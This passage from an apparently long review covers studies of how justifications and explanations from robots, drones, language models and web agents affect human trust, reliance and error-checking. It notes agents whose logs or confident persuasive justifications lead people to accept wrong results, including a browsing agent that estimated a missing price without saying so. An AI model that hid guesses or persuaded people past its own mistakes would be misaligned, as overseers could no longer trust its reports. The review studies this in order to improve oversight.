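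Luebbers and colleagues recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 13 who found no treasure or were repeatedly inactive. The other 91 played two rounds of 60 turns each on an 18-by-27 grid with 25 treasures, and earned five cents for each one they found. Between 17 and 19 people received each of the four forms of justification, and 19 received none, but everyone saw the recommended path.

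| Measure | Policy-based | Environment-based | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| The same, on turns that called for a justification | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Seconds per move | 1.35 | 2.06 | 1.90 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Rated interpretability (1–7) | 4.28 | 5.20 | – |

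Policy-based justifications led to significantly more compliance and more treasure than environment-based ones or no justification. The global policy-based version did best, with 84.7% compliance and 9.28 treasures. Yet players rated policy-based justifications lower than environment-based ones for trust, intelligence and interpretability.

Environment-based justifications didn't differ significantly from no justification on compliance, treasures or trust. Policy-based ones didn't differ significantly from no justification on trust either, so the study can't establish whether one form raised trust or the other lowered it. These ratings come from 80 players, after Luebbers and colleagues discarded 11 surveys with inattentive or inconsistent answers. The interpretability score measures only how well players felt they understood, since nobody tested what they had learned.

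Over the whole game, the policy-based groups followed the advice nearly 13 percentage points more often than the control group. On the turns that called for a justification, the gap was only 7 points, which could be chance, so the reason for the extra compliance is unclear. Players who accepted a new path may have stayed on it for several turns, or the justifications may have made them more willing to follow the drones in general.

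The two types also differed in presentation. Policy-based justifications were single sentences that stated the comparison outright, while environment-based ones alternated between old and new probabilities every 1.5 seconds and left players to draw the conclusion. On turns with a justification, players took 2.93 seconds to move when it was environment-based and 1.70 seconds when it was policy-based. Luebbers and colleagues read the longer time as a sign of more deliberate thought, but players may have spent part of it deciphering the display. Putting the environment-based justification in a sentence, such as "the chance of treasure there has risen from 10% to 40%", would have made the comparison fairer.

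The drones also gave good advice. Players who followed it more tended to find more treasure, with a correlation of 0.77. Luebbers and colleagues expect policy-based justifications from incompetent drones to make players do worse, but the experiment didn't test this because no group received bad advice. Winikoff's study of contrastive explanations has the same gap, because both of its systems were trustworthy.

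### Showing the advice, the evidence or both

An earlier experiment by the same group varied whether people saw a recommendation at all. *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust* (Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes) summarises the results. Participants used a simulated drone to search for mines hidden in a grid of boxes, which a headset projected onto the floor. The drone showed them arrows to the next box, a coloured map of where the mines were likely to be, or both.

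People rated the arrows and map together highest for trust and interpretability, and they finished faster with the arrows, with or without the map, than with the map alone. They also departed from the recommended path more often when they could see the map beside the arrows. According to Luebbers and Hayes (2024), in *Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, these departures did not worsen their performance. With arrows alone, some participants treated every suggestion as correct while others often ignored them, depending largely on their earlier experience with AI and robots.

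This seems to favour giving the teammate both "wear gear" and "the chance of danger is 7.7%". But the treasure hunt offers little support for this, since its environment-based groups also saw a recommended path with probabilities and trusted the drones only slightly more than the control group did. One difference is that the headset showed the map throughout, whereas the treasure hunt showed probabilities only when the advice changed.

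In a smaller study, *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues asked 36 people to play Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden colour code, with a robot that sometimes suggested poor guesses. Its explanations gave a confidence level, a counterfactual or the most important features. The feature explanations reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among people who played well on their own. Among weaker players, they reduced only under-reliance, perhaps because these players couldn't use the features to recognise a bad suggestion. The results are preliminary and the groups were small, so they only suggest that the best form of explanation depends on the listener's skill.

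### When a justification is worth the interruption

People in the headset experiment found sudden changes of path confusing and wanted an explanation for them. Explaining every move would have costs too, because it takes up attention and people stop responding to repeated messages. Luebbers and colleagues therefore built a rule for their treasure hunt that estimates two mismatches between the drones and the player:

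- D is the difference between the reward the drones expect from their recommended path and the reward the player expects from their own.
- T measures how far the two paths diverge. It adds up γ^d over every square that is on one path but not the other, where d is the square's distance from the player and γ is a number between 0 and 1, so nearby differences count most.

The value of a justification is the largest of three weighted combinations:

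V = max(w₁D, w₂T, w₃D + w₄T)

The drones offer a justification if V > C, where C is the attention and effort it takes from the player. Designers have to tune the weights and C for each task.

Suppose the scouting robot advises gear at the start of a two-scan mission, with an expected loss of 1. After two clear scans, it changes its advice, with an expected loss of 0.54, so D is 0.46. If w₁ is 1 and C is 0.3, the robot should justify the change.

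The system can't observe what the player expects, so it assumes they still expect what the last recommendation implied. This can fail when the advice stays the same. On a mission with one scan, the robot advises gear before the scan and again after a clear result, so D and T are both zero and it offers no justification. But a teammate who sees the clear result may well expect to go in without gear and want to know why the advice hasn't changed.

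Luebbers and colleagues tested the rule by showing videos of three 21-turn games to ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The videos paused where a justification could appear, and the students rated how useful one would be there.

| Timing | Justifications per game | Mean usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Every four turns | 5 | 2.74 |
| When V exceeds C | 5 | 4.16 |

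The rule and the regular schedule produced the same number of justifications, so the higher rating must come from when the justifications were given. But the raters were ten experts who watched the game instead of playing it. The main experiment used the rule for all four forms, so it couldn't test whether better timing also leads to better decisions.

### Right and wrong answers from language models

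Experiments with language models more often include wrong advice on purpose. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the graduates couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. Five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers.

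| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw none, but no more wrong ones, and they judged as accurately as people who saw both sides (60.4% for both groups). Even the one-sided argument increased acceptance of right answers more than acceptance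 of wrong ones.

Participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. However, each percentage rests on about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points between groups could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that participants judged poorly whatever they saw, since they accepted about half of the wrong answers.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full reasoning. A different model had written the one-sided arguments after seeing the answer, so they couldn't have been accounts of how DeepSeek R1 reached it. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% when they didn't find it helpful.

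A larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), found clearer evidence of over-reliance. In it, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. When the supporting details contradicted themselves, people relied less on the wrong answer than when they saw no details.

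Sources and contradictions both give the reader a way to discover a mistake. The scouting robot could do the same by showing its scan results and its sensor's error rate beside its advice. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* mentions research in which citations raised people's trust even when the citations gave little support to the answer.

Showing the parts of a judgment can also mislead people. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI system that examined photographs and written specifications. Some participants saw only the system's overall assessment, while others also saw what it had concluded from each source. The researchers chose cases in which the overall assessment was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two sources agreed.

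Seeing that the sources agreed made people follow the advice more often, even when it was wrong, while seeing that they disagreed changed nothing. Written explanations improved accuracy, but they also made people follow the advice more often whether it was right or wrong. Following advice that is right three times out of four improves accuracy even if people get no better at spotting mistakes.

The design is somewhat unfair to the participants, because agreement between sources is usually a good sign and they could not have known that it was uninformative here. Still, agreement can also be uninformative in practice, such as when a wall hides a threat from both of the scouting robot's scans.

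The effect of a form also depends on the listener's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their own first choice for a wrong suggestion. People without experience of AI did so 73.3% of the time when they read a text explanation, compared with 40.2% across all types of explanation. Experienced people did so 36.9% of the time with text but 59.0% with bar charts. A designer who tests a justification only on experienced colleagues could therefore choose a form that misleads people new to AI.

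In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws, and those who reported more trust and agreement tended to detect fewer errors. Trust may have made them less careful, or they may have kept their trust because they missed the errors.

### Checking an agent's work

Most of these experiments concern systems that give advice, and there is much less evidence about agents that take actions themselves. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user also has to judge whether it should have acted at all.

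*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), one of the larger studies, observed 248 people using a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan before it acted, and some participants could edit the plan or step in while the agent carried it out. Their involvement helped correct poor plans and mistakes in execution, but it didn't bring their trust into line with whether the task had succeeded. The paper suggests that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took considerable mental effort and occasionally made a good plan worse.

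In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how people check the work of an agent that browses the web. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants could read the agent's full log of steps and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six of these, the agent had failed to find the youth ticket price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed.

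The second study compared three ways of presenting finished work, each of which relies on a different form of justification:

| Presentation | Form of justification | Errors found in wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | Plan | 39% |
| Text linked to highlighted screenshots | Observations | 52% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | Conditions | 65% |

People who missed an error with any of these presentations often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly, just as a complete chain of causal links doesn't show that a robot chose the right plan. The checklist seems to have helped by drawing attention to the requirements for the result and the agent's assumptions. However, the percentages represent 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, and each presentation came with different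 tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full log. Participants found errors faster than with the log alone (230 seconds instead of 271), but their overall accuracy barely changed (77% against 73%). When they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the log alone. The checklist showed a green tick wherever the log recorded that the agent had met a requirement, even if the log was wrong, so the ticks may have reassured people without adding evidence. With 12 participants, these effects are uncertain, but they suggest that a checklist needs to include a check of the result itself as well as the agent's own record.

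### Is persuasion a legitimate aim?

Luebbers and colleagues define justifications as explanations meant to convince or influence a teammate. Persuasion is useful because ignoring good advice can be as harmful as following bad advice. In the treasure hunt, players given policy-based justifications found 41% more treasure than players given none. A rescue worker in a burning building may have no time to study a probability map. Compliant teammates are also more predictable, so robots can plan around them more easily. Anybody who gives a good reason hopes it will convince, so trying to influence someone can't be objectionable in itself.

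A person often works with an agent to catch its mistakes, and a justification that makes people follow any advice defeats that purpose. Luebbers and colleagues say that policy-based justifications persuade people partly because they leave little room to question their accuracy. A player who reads "8 treasures against 6" can't check this against what they know about the maze.

Persuasion can also succeed without making people better at judging for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI reduced belief in false claims but built no lasting skill at recognising them. That is a good result if the aim is to correct one belief, but not if people will later have to manage without help. A teammate who learns to obey the scouting robot has the same problem when they have to search a building without it.

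Luebbers and Hayes recommend policy-based justifications where the robot is likely to give good advice and, to make people think harder where it isn't, environment-based ones. In one headset design, the drone would choose between them based on its own confidence.

This works only if the drone's confidence is justified. After two clear scans, the scouting robot with dust on its sensor would confidently choose the persuasive form and report that going in without gear has the smaller expected loss, although it is the worse choice. An environment-based justification would at least mention the scans, and a teammate who had noticed the dust could object. Competence therefore has to be judged from records of past results, not from the agent's own estimate.

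The key question in this disagreement is whether a justification would have convinced people just as easily if the advice had been wrong. If so, a good decision depends entirely on good advice, because the listener does nothing to catch bad advice. Dodson and colleagues' course adviser could make a poor choice sound attractive in this way, because it keeps only the statistics that favour the course it recommends. A justification that convinces people mainly when the advice is right persuades them by informing them, and there is little reason to object to it.

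Designers can measure this by including deliberately wrong advice in a trial and comparing how often people accept right and wrong advice. They can use a simulator so that mistakes injure nobody. For the scouting robot, they could include some buildings where the sensor is faulty and check whether people enter unprotected more often after hearing "the expected loss is smaller without gear" than after hearing "two scans found nothing, but my sensor misses 30% of dangerous buildings".
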